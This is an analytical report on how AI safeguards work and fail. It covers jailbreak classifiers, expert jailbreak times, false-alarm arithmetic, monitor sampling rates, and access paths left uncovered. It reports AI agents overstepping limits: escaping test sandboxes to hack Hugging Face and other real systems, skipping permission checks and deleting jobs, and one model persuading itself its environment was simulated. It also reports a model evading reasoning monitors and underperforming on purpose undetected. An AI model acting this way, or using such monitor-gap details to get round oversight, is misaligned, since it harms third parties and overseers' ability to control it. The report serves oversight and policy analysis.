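The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the system were no better than the old design, we would expect testers to find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that discoveries are independent, which favours the final system. The result therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the final system is better than the old design, and it doesn't show whether it is better than the two intermediate systems. The rates are also hard to compare because the systems guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed over time.

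In an estimated 1,736 hours, testers also found no attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. Testers had found four such attacks on the old design, after an average of 27 hours each. However, the bounty programme's paid testers also failed to find one against the two-stage system without a probe, and outside experts then found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A clean bounty result is therefore some evidence in the final system's favour, but it doesn't show that no attack exists.

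The 3.5 per cent is a share of the compute the old classifiers used, not of what Claude uses. If those classifiers added roughly the 23.7 per cent that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system would add a little under 1 per cent to the compute needed to run the model.

The refusal figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Anthropic ran the system in "shadow" mode, which normally means that it records its verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05 per cent of queries and sent about 5.5 per cent to the second stage. The fairer comparison seems to be with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, which refused 0.073 per cent. On that basis refusals fell by about a third. Cunningham and colleagues instead compare the 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, which makes the improvement look sevenfold.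 The final system refuses slightly more than either of the two intermediate systems, and its large gain is in computation.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' safeguards from outside and measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on jailbreaks that get answers to forbidden questions about biology. The experts took 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, because they could use a weakness that was already public. The later one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute links such progress to extra layers of protection, including real-time monitors like Anthropic's, and to companies' work on finding and repairing weaknesses quickly.

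Seven hours is one working day for an expert, and the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It expects that a novice would need far longer, but a novice may be able to use an attack that someone else has published. The 10-minute result shows how quickly a safeguard can fall once a working method is public. The protection therefore depends on both how long the first attack takes to find and how fast the operator notices an attack and repairs the component.

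Protection is also very uneven. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute described a model whose safeguards took his team about 5 hours to defeat on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. This is probably because companies build dedicated classifiers for a few dangerous subjects and leave the rest mostly to the model's own refusals. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that a model's capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. Robustness seemed to depend more on how much effort a company had put into its defences.

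A July 2026 comparison suggests that the gap between companies is still large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat four leading models' safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak attempt FAR.AI made, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, and the estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

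"Withstood every attack" covers only the attacks that FAR.AI tried. It is compatible with AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. For a mandate, the hundredfold spread matters more than the ranking. If a law required only that a classifier be present, a company could comply with one that costs an attacker almost nothing to defeat.

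### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare enough. In an invented example, a service handles 1 billion messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier has 95 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Each day the classifier would correctly flag about 950 harmful messages and wrongly flag about 1 million harmless ones.

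1. The classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful messages.
2. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,999,000, which is about 1 million.
3. Of all the flagged messages, about 0.1 per cent are harmful.

A second stage could then read only the flagged messages. With 90 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it would still flag 855 of the 950 harmful messages and about 10,000 of the million harmless ones. About 8 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct, roughly 80 times the share after the first stage, but the system would miss 145 harmful messages a day instead of 50.

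If a share *p* of messages is harmful, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, this is close to *rp*/*f*. Perfect recall in the first stage would add only 50 correct flags to a million flags. But cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would make each flag almost ten times as likely to be right.

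This arithmetic limits what an operator can reasonably do with a flag. If a person needed five minutes to review each one, the first stage's flags would require more than 10,000 full-time reviewers, and the flags left after both stages would require about 110. Refusing one answer because of an 8 per cent chance that the flag is correct may be acceptable when the danger is a biological weapon. Automatically closing every flagged account would shut out about 12 innocent users for every guilty one, if each flag came from a different person.

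The example treats every message as a separate event, but in practice both kinds of error cluster. An attacker with a universal jailbreak may get nearly all his messages through, while one without it gets almost none through, so an average recall of 85.5 per cent describes neither attacker. This is a good reason to test for universal jailbreaks as well as measure recall message by message.

### Refusals, computation and delay

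Wrongful refusals are concentrated among people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden subject. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. An overall refusal rate of 0.05 per cent can therefore obscure a serious problem for these users. As an illustration, if 1 per cent of queries were about biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, 5 per cent of those queries would be refused. A company that reported only the average would be accurate, but it would leave out a refusal rate high enough to give a virologist good reason to change provider.

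The 0.05 per cent also includes both correct and wrongful refusals. Almost all of them are wrongful if dangerous requests are anywhere near as rare as in the example above, but a smaller share are if attackers send a lot of traffic. Counting flags can't distinguish the two kinds, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged exchanges. They also have to read a sample of the exchanges that passed, because what the classifier missed can only be found there.

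The computation required is now a weaker objection, at least for classifiers that screen user requests. But the method that needs the least compute reads the model's internal numbers, so a deployer with only API access would have to pay for a separate classifier. Monitoring an agent's conduct also seems to need more compute than screening requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost" for running its monitor for unauthorised actions on all external use of Astra that involves tools.

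Extra computation doesn't always delay the answer. Sharma and colleagues designed their output classifier to assess the text at every token, so an answer can appear as the model generates it. In a two-stage system, only exchanges that the first stage escalates might need to wait for the slower check. In Anthropic's trial, the first stage escalated 5.5 per cent of traffic.

### What the misuse tests don't measure

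All these tests use questions that are each forbidden on their own, so they can't measure how often attackers spread harmless-looking steps over several conversations or accounts, or how much that helps them. An exchange classifier can assess those steps together only if they appear in one conversation.

A classifier may also lack the knowledge to interpret the text it checks. To save money, developers usually build classifiers from smaller models than the ones they guard. Anthropic's second stage, for instance, uses its small Haiku model to check the larger Sonnet. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable system may even be easier to attack if its monitor can't follow the conversation. This weakness might matter most for new science, where the dangerous idea is new to both the classifier and the people who wrote its rules.

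The grading has a similar problem. In both Anthropic studies, a language model scored each answer against a list of expected points that it had also generated. This score measures how detailed an answer is, and a detailed answer can be wrong. The institute likewise cautions of its own results that a model that complies with a forbidden request has not necessarily given accurate information, or information that a novice could use.

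This last gap may make the tests overstate the risk, because getting past a classifier often makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, and it answered 74.2 per cent correctly, but only 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks of the kind that had defeated the old classifiers. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive much poorer advice than the model could give. The team doesn't find this very reassuring, because the damage varied so much between the two attacks that someone could probably devise one that does less.

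### Models that act outside their instructions

Researchers can test a component against malicious users by hiring people to attack it and counting how often they succeed. It is harder to test whether the component would catch a model that misbehaves on its own, because serious cases are rare. To get more of them, researchers have to instruct the model to misbehave or put it in a simulation that it may recognise as one.

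Such cases do happen outside simulations. The UK AI Security Institute has disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its routine cyber evaluations in 2026. But a handful of incidents isn't enough to estimate what share of misbehaviour a monitor detects.

The most detailed recent evidence is OpenAI's investigation of Astra's "monitorability", meaning how well monitoring systems can be expected to detect its misbehaviour. OpenAI published the investigation in September 2026, on the day it released the model. The investigation compared three monitors. One received the inputs and the model's written reasoning, another received the inputs, outputs and tool calls, and the third, the kind OpenAI uses in production, received everything.

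OpenAI tested the monitors under two conditions. In the non-adversarial condition, the testers did nothing to influence what the model revealed, but Astra's reasoning still revealed less than that of earlier models. The monitor with access to everything also performed significantly worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths", according to OpenAI's finding quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*.

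In the adversarial condition, the testers tried to get Astra to evade the monitors:

- In one test, merely telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, and it then occasionally escaped a monitor that saw only reasoning.
- When testers told it to underperform deliberately in evaluations, it could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect exactly that.
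- OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide working reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

The last result is reassuring, because it suggests that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. But OpenAI found that Astra could do far more than earlier models with its reasoning switched off, and work by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that the length of the tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not currently plan to let customers switch the reasoning off. It is still investigating why Astra has become better at controlling its reasoning. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning itself.

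This may not matter much for many severe kinds of misbehaviour if a component can watch the model's actions instead. OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the model's reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to detect this way. If a model does safety research poorly, for example, its actions alone may not reveal whether it was unable or unwilling to do better.

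OpenAI found that Astra misbehaves less than Sol, but some of the difference could be misbehaviour that its monitor missed in Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent, with simulated tools. The monitor found serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. It judged the runs by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI had found that Astra's reasoning reveals less.

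I doubt this explains all of it. In separate workplace simulations, OpenAI counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. Under the standard settings, Astra caused them in 3.0 per cent of cases and Sol in 8.0 per cent. In another OpenAI test, a second model blocked one of their commands. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, usually by attempting something very similar, and Astra never did.

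Results from hacking exercises are mixed. In one set of extremely hard problems, OpenAI planted a tempting target that was out of bounds. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4 per cent of the time, while Astra never attacked it. But in its own simulated hacking exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra made forbidden attacks on outside software suppliers more often than previous OpenAI models did. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because the results are so sensitive to the set-up, it would be unwise to base a legal threshold on any one of them.

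All of this is less certain when models suspect they are being tested. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found such awareness in about half of samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. To check whether awareness explained its own result, OpenAI left out the tasks where either model voiced a suspicion. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags, but this check can't exclude cases where a model suspected a test and didn't write it down.

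OpenAI treats the model's own alignment as the main line of defence and monitoring as the second. It expects that if future models become harder to monitor at a similar rate, it would soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

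## Which uses of a company's own model escape the component?

A developer that keeps a model's weights (its trained parameters) on computers it controls or rents could in principle put the component on every access path. But developers leave some paths uncovered on purpose, for example to measure what a model can do, and others by mistake.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what one company's component covers and what it exempts. Anthropic introduced these safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Classifiers read inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of content, which at first covered only biological weapons. The same classifiers read requests for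 help with cyberattacks but were not designed to block them. Knowing that a path has a classifier is therefore of little use without knowing which subjects it covers.

Anthropic also exempts some customers. After checking that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy, Anthropic may switch off particular classifier actions for that organisation. It keeps monitoring the organisation's use and can switch the classifiers back on. Anthropic's companion report on the same safeguards states more directly that some users can reach models whose output the classifiers don't restrict.

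Offline monitoring is a slower check that backs up the real-time classifiers by analyzing traffic afterwards. It can be more accurate because nobody is waiting for an answer, but it can't withdraw an answer already sent, and it can analyze only the traffic Anthropic has kept.

By 2026 Anthropic's generally released models also had classifiers against cyberattacks. The main access paths now look roughly like this:

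| Access path | What the component normally inspects | What is relaxed | Who decides | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Inputs and outputs, in real time, on a few dangerous subjects | Nothing for ordinary users | Developer | Refusal rates for specialists such as virologists |
| Programming interface | The same | Some monitoring of agents, if requests carry no lasting conversation identifier (OpenAI) | Developer, and the customer who builds the application | The share of traffic affected |
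| Cloud reseller | The same real-time classifiers (Anthropic) | Possibly some offline monitoring | Developer and reseller | How monitoring differs between platforms |
| Customer-specific fine-tuning | No entry in Anthropic's 2025 list of measures | Possibly accuracy, because training changes the model | Developer and customer | Whether the developer retests the component on each customised model |
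| Accounts with no data retention | Each request as it arrives | Later review, and links between requests on different days | Developer and customer, by contract | How many accounts have such terms |
| Trusted access | Compliance with the terms of the exemption | Blocking on the exempted subjects | Developer | The number of users and the breadth of their exemptions |
| Government use | Depends on the agreement | Cyber safeguards, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Developer and agency | Terms for agencies that do work other than testing |
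| Contractors who rate answers | Until April 2026, nothing on biology (Anthropic) | Blocking and logging | Nobody, because it was a mistake | Whether similar gaps exist |
| Internal deployment | Samples, mostly afterwards | Most blocking and, for some staff, all monitoring | Developer | Weaknesses that Anthropic has withheld from the public |
| Training and evaluation | Until summer 2026, mostly samples, afterwards | Safeguards on the subject under test | Developer and outside testers | The share of training now monitored |

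The developer has a say in every deliberate exemption in the table, and for internal deployment nobody else does.

### Resellers, custom models and deleted records

Anthropic promises the same real-time classifiers and access rules wherever a customer reaches Claude, including through another company's cloud. Offline monitoring and fixes for newly discovered holes also extend to every environment, but "with some technical implementation differences", which Anthropic doesn't explain. The differences could matter because offline monitoring is one of the ways Anthropic finds attacks that got past the real-time classifiers. It aims to close the holes those attacks used within days or weeks. If monitoring were weaker on one reseller's platform, an attack there might go unnoticed for longer.

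Fine-tuning means training a copy of the model further on a customer's own data. It leaves a separate component unchanged, but it may shift the model's internal patterns enough to reduce the recall of activation classifiers. The only way to find out is to repeat the recall test on each customised copy, so the amount of testing grows with the number of customers.

Accounts with no data retention exist to protect confidentiality. A bank or a hospital may have good reason, or a legal duty, to keep its data out of other companies' records. The component can still check each request as it arrives without storing it, but the provider can't notice a pattern over several days or search old traffic when it learns of a new attack.

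Anthropic has decided that this loss is too great for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a web forum post by lebovic, shares the company's notice that it will keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, both on its own platform and on other companies' platforms. Anthropic promises to use the data only for safety and not to train new models on it.

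Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, gives two reasons, according to a commentary of the same name on the personal site ai.rud.is (2026). First, cyberattacks and weapons projects consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. Second, thieves sometimes use a customer's stolen account against that customer, and Anthropic caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests. A customer might accept the second reason out of self-interest.

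Retaining traffic has real drawbacks for customers, though. A commenter in lebovic's thread points out that a programming agent's traffic can contain a company's whole codebase, and the notice promises deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases". ai.rud.is expects heavily regulated customers to leave. A 30-day window also doesn't cover everything, because OpenAI expects biological misuse to take weeks or months. A provider could expose less of the customer's material by keeping classifier scores for longer than the text, but a reviewer with only a score couldn't check whether it was right.

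### One model with two sets of safeguards

ai.rud.is reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is the general release and has broader blocking classifiers. Mythos 5 is available by invitation through Project Glasswing, a collaboration to secure critical software, and runs without cyber safeguards. Before release, Anthropic found in testing that the model's ability to attack computer systems had advanced greatly, and it withheld the model from the public until Fable 5's safeguards were ready.

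The component thus accounts for most of the difference between the public product and the one for selected partners. Testing Fable 5 with its classifiers on shows how well the classifiers work, but not what a Mythos 5 user could do. A law requiring a component for "the model" would also be ambiguous, because the same weights are available both with the full component and with part of it removed.

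Such pairs exist because people who defend software need to find its flaws before attackers do, and they ask the model many of the same questions. A classifier that reads only the text can't distinguish defenders from attackers. Vetting users sometimes can, so it makes sense to give known defenders access that the public can't have. If a few hundred vetted users find and repair flaws in software that millions of people run, the exemption may well prevent more harm than it permits.

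That depends on the unrestricted version reaching only the people whom the developer vetted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. Despite the vetting of Mythos users, the key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, with no biological classifiers set to block. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors got no model weights or customer data.

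An outsider could also try to take over an exempted user's agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Anthropic considers meaningful help with biological weapons by this route extremely unlikely. One of its arguments, as ai.rud.is summarises it, is that if hijacking other people's agents worked reliably, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and no such business seems to have succeeded. This is decent evidence against a mass trade in hijacked agents, but weaker evidence about an attacker who needs only one particular agent and can keep trying after many failures.

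### A path that Anthropic had overlooked

Developers hire large numbers of people to talk with their models and rate the answers, and use the ratings in training. Anthropic first deployed models with biological classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where this work took place. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these workers, but Anthropic later concluded that many of these companies' checks couldn't have stopped a person who wanted help with a chemical or biological weapon.

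The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. An operator checking this path would have seen no flags, just as if the traffic had been harmless.

Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62 and found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most conversations were short.

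That is probably right, but staff read only 30 of the roughly 380 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have suited their purpose. If someone did use such a job as cover, their transcripts would most likely be among the 350 or so that nobody read.

The Risk Report of February 2026 rated the danger from Anthropic's models without considering these platforms. Anthropic has since raised that rating from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind. A developer can estimate recall by testing the paths it knows about, but it can't test paths missing from its list, so the reliability of its coverage estimate depends on how complete the list is.

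### Inside the company

Some models never reach customers. Anthropic's Model 2 is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and Anthropic has no plans to release it. The Next Web reports that Model 2 has not been through the full set of pre-release tests. The component on Anthropic's products does not cover this model.

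What Anthropic has instead is a pair of offline monitors, themselves Claude models, that read a share of internal traffic. The share varies enormously with the kind of traffic, as the figures from the August Risk Report show:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with long reasoning, from common agent harnesses | The model's output | 100% |
| Answers with long reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
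| Consequential tool calls from common programming agents | The prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | The prompt and the output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The prompt and the output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A low sampling rate is less of a problem if an agent misbehaves over many steps, because the monitor has many chances to catch one of them. If it picks each request independently with probability *s*, the chance that it reads at least one of *n* bad requests is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. At a rate of 25 per cent, it has a 94 per cent chance of reading at least one of ten bad tool calls. At 0.2 per cent, the chance is only 18 per cent even with 100 bad requests. The monitor may also read a bad request without recognising the problem, and a second stage passes only about 50 cases a week to human researchers.

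The monitoring also has gaps that don't show up in sampling rates. Anthropic discloses that it doesn't cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it, but withholds the details. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because there is no record to examine. Controls that Anthropic has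 since added would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

Researchers do need some exemptions. Someone building a classifier for dangerous chemistry has to generate dangerous chemistry for it to classify. But this is a reason to turn off blocking, not logging. Customer privacy is seldom a reason either, because the users are the company's own staff. The remaining reason is the cost of running a large model over all internal traffic, which may explain why only a sample is checked, but not why an employee would have no logs at all.

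Anthropic argues that a seriously misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, would probably have shown up somewhere in the monitored traffic. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replies that the company didn't notice its models had broken into real websites during evaluations until a review prompted by events at another company.

### What was running when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

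Those events began during a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was using hacking exercises to measure how well several models could attack software. Agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were apparently looking for solutions to the exercises. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

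OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows fairly exactly which oversight was active. The classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests from customers were not in use. Neither were the system prompts from OpenAI's products or "auto-review", in which a second model checks an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had concentrated them on its staff's programming work and not on research. A conventional security tool was monitoring the network.

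That tool worked, and people had noticed trouble even earlier. OpenAI gives this sequence:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules, during earlier research work.
- On 27 June the security tool reported suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the hacking evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded an internal service, staff found that someone had taken control of it. They shut the service down and repaired it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.
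- On 8 July agents reached the internet again.
- On 19 July the tool raised another alert. The next day OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* focuses on the first two of these signals. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could, with hindsight, have led to an earlier response. Better detection alone would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because staff already had the alert, knew which evaluation had caused it and let the evaluation continue.

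OpenAI writes that the safeguards on its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe", and offers three pieces of evidence. Its customer classifiers flag the dangerous answers that models give in these exercises. Auto-review, applied afterwards to some of the runs involved, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Models also compromised out-of-bounds systems less than 1% as often when OpenAI gave them the harness and system prompt from its programming product.

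The first point is weaker than it seems, because a classifier that blocks hacking would have blocked the exercises along with the break-in, making the test impossible. The result for auto-review is more relevant, because that component checks particular actions. But OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and it comes from runs that the company already knew to be bad. In normal use, auto-review either blocks an action or asks the user to confirm it, and an automated evaluation has no user to ask. The system prompt isn't a separate component, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves some break-ins if a company runs an exercise often enough.

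The main model also had no customer version to which such safeguards could have applied. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a prototype it never intended to release, and has since deactivated and encrypted it.

### Anthropic's breaches and the British test

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that these also happened in hacking evaluations, with the cyber safeguards deliberately turned off. An outside company ran the test environment and had left it connected to the internet by mistake, so the models didn't need to break out of it. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Ai.rud.is puts the sampling rate for the relevant traffic at 0.2 per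 cent, which Anthropic's post neither confirms nor contradicts.

The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from US Representative Casar's office. Anthropic began the review that found it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its systems would ever have caught the incidents on their own.

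A customer-facing filter would again have blocked the exercises along with the attacks, and one that allowed the exercises might have allowed the attacks too. In one case, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. To a classifier that read only the conversation, Claude would have appeared to be attacking its assigned target. To detect the problem, a component would have needed information about the limits of the exercise and which machine the model was really connected to.

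Claude also had incomplete information, since its instructions stated that it had no internet access. But that doesn't fully explain its behaviour. The letter quotes Anthropic's account of a case in which Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated. Anthropic has since admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

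The UK government's AI Security Institute had the same problem as the companies in an evaluation in late July, but it had given the models internet access deliberately, not through a mistaken connection. It ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets. Ai.rud.is counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off.

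### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it built a classifier to monitor the tests. The classifier looks for signs that a model is trying to escape its environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If it finds any, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It does not block the hacking exercise itself, so the evaluation can still measure what the model can do.

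This weakens the argument that safety testing requires an exemption from oversight. Testers have to turn off the classifier for the subject they are testing, because otherwise they measure the classifier instead of the model, but they can leave on a component that enforces the limits of the test. The remaining exemption is narrow, and its risk depends mainly on whether that component detects an escape in time.

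Anthropic also searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its isolation software. Models had exploited faulty settings in several cases, but none of these led to harm outside. Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents running on its most advanced models, and is building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

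It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to similar practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before each evaluation. The prompt should state restrictions as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment, which may be false. A monitor given the permitted scope should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model exceeds that scope.

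Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents with an impossible task tend to look for a way round it. OpenAI's figures support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that its agents discussed with one another on an improvised message board.

As of 31 August, Anthropic was still writing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5 for other purposes. Customers of models with full safeguards, such as Fable 5, don't have to follow them.

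OpenAI restricted its research systems' access to the internet and moved risky work into stronger isolation. In a larger change, it now aims to extend its monitoring of models' reasoning to every workload in which a model is connected to tools, including internal programming and the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is also watching more closely which tools the agents use and what they do with them.

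OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the people on call needed a reason to stop the evaluation. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

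OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their actions quite openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate knowing what to look for, and an attack can progress far within an hour. According to the report's timeline, agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 05:04 they had shared working credentials with one another. A monitor that first noticed an attack at that stage would need to stop it automatically.

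Küsters objects more generally in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a monitor able to spot misbehaviour in one run may not raise useful alarms across millions. At one false alarm per thousand runs, a million runs would produce 1,000 false alerts, and staff would have half an hour to refute each one or else stop somebody's research. They would soon want a higher alert threshold or become quick to dismiss alerts. Something similar had already happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated flags on faulty training tasks as false alarms, which kept the tasks in use for longer.

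Training poses a further difficulty because it changes the model. If a monitor stops a run or lowers its reward whenever the reasoning looks suspicious, the model may learn to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, which would make the monitor less useful everywhere else. Anthropic found in spring 2026 that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, although it works hard to avoid doing so. When it adapted its new classifier for training, it changed the design to avoid encouraging evasion. At the end of August it was still holding back some high-risk training tasks until staff could review them by hand or a newer version of the classifier was ready.

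## What can a requirement do once the weights are out of the developer's hands?

Anthropic and OpenAI can close the gaps in their own coverage because they control the computers their models run on. But once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, whoever holds a copy decides whether an oversight component runs alongside it.

Published weights are a very large file of numbers. To get an answer, the user loads the file into a program that does the arithmetic, and several such programs are free. A filter is a separate program, often with a model of its own, and it can inspect a message only if the first program passes the message to it. Even if the developer publishes an excellent filter with the weights, the user can leave it out. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think such filters can be very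 valuable to release but call them "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model.

An optional filter still has some use. A hospital that builds a patient service on an open model probably wants one, and a law could require the hospital to run it, because regulators can find the hospital and it has a reputation to protect. But such a law would mostly bind people who had no plans to misuse the model.

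Refusals that the developer trained into the model stay in the weights after release, but further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most users don't need the skill to do this themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The difficulty of removing a safeguard therefore matters mainly for the first person who does it.

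The developer can't withdraw a bad release either once others have downloaded the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which, according to Casper and colleagues, is downloaded over 3 million times a month.

### Stolen weights, foreign hosts and personal devices

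A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without its filters. Anthropic's general release, Fable 5, and its invitation-only Mythos 5 reportedly have identical weights, so anyone who stole the first would also have the second. A requirement to run an oversight component has no effect on a stolen copy, so the relevant requirement is to guard the weights beforehand. Theft puts a model in fewer hands than publication does, at least until the thief shares it, but a stolen model can be the most capable in the world, whereas open models usually trail the best closed ones.

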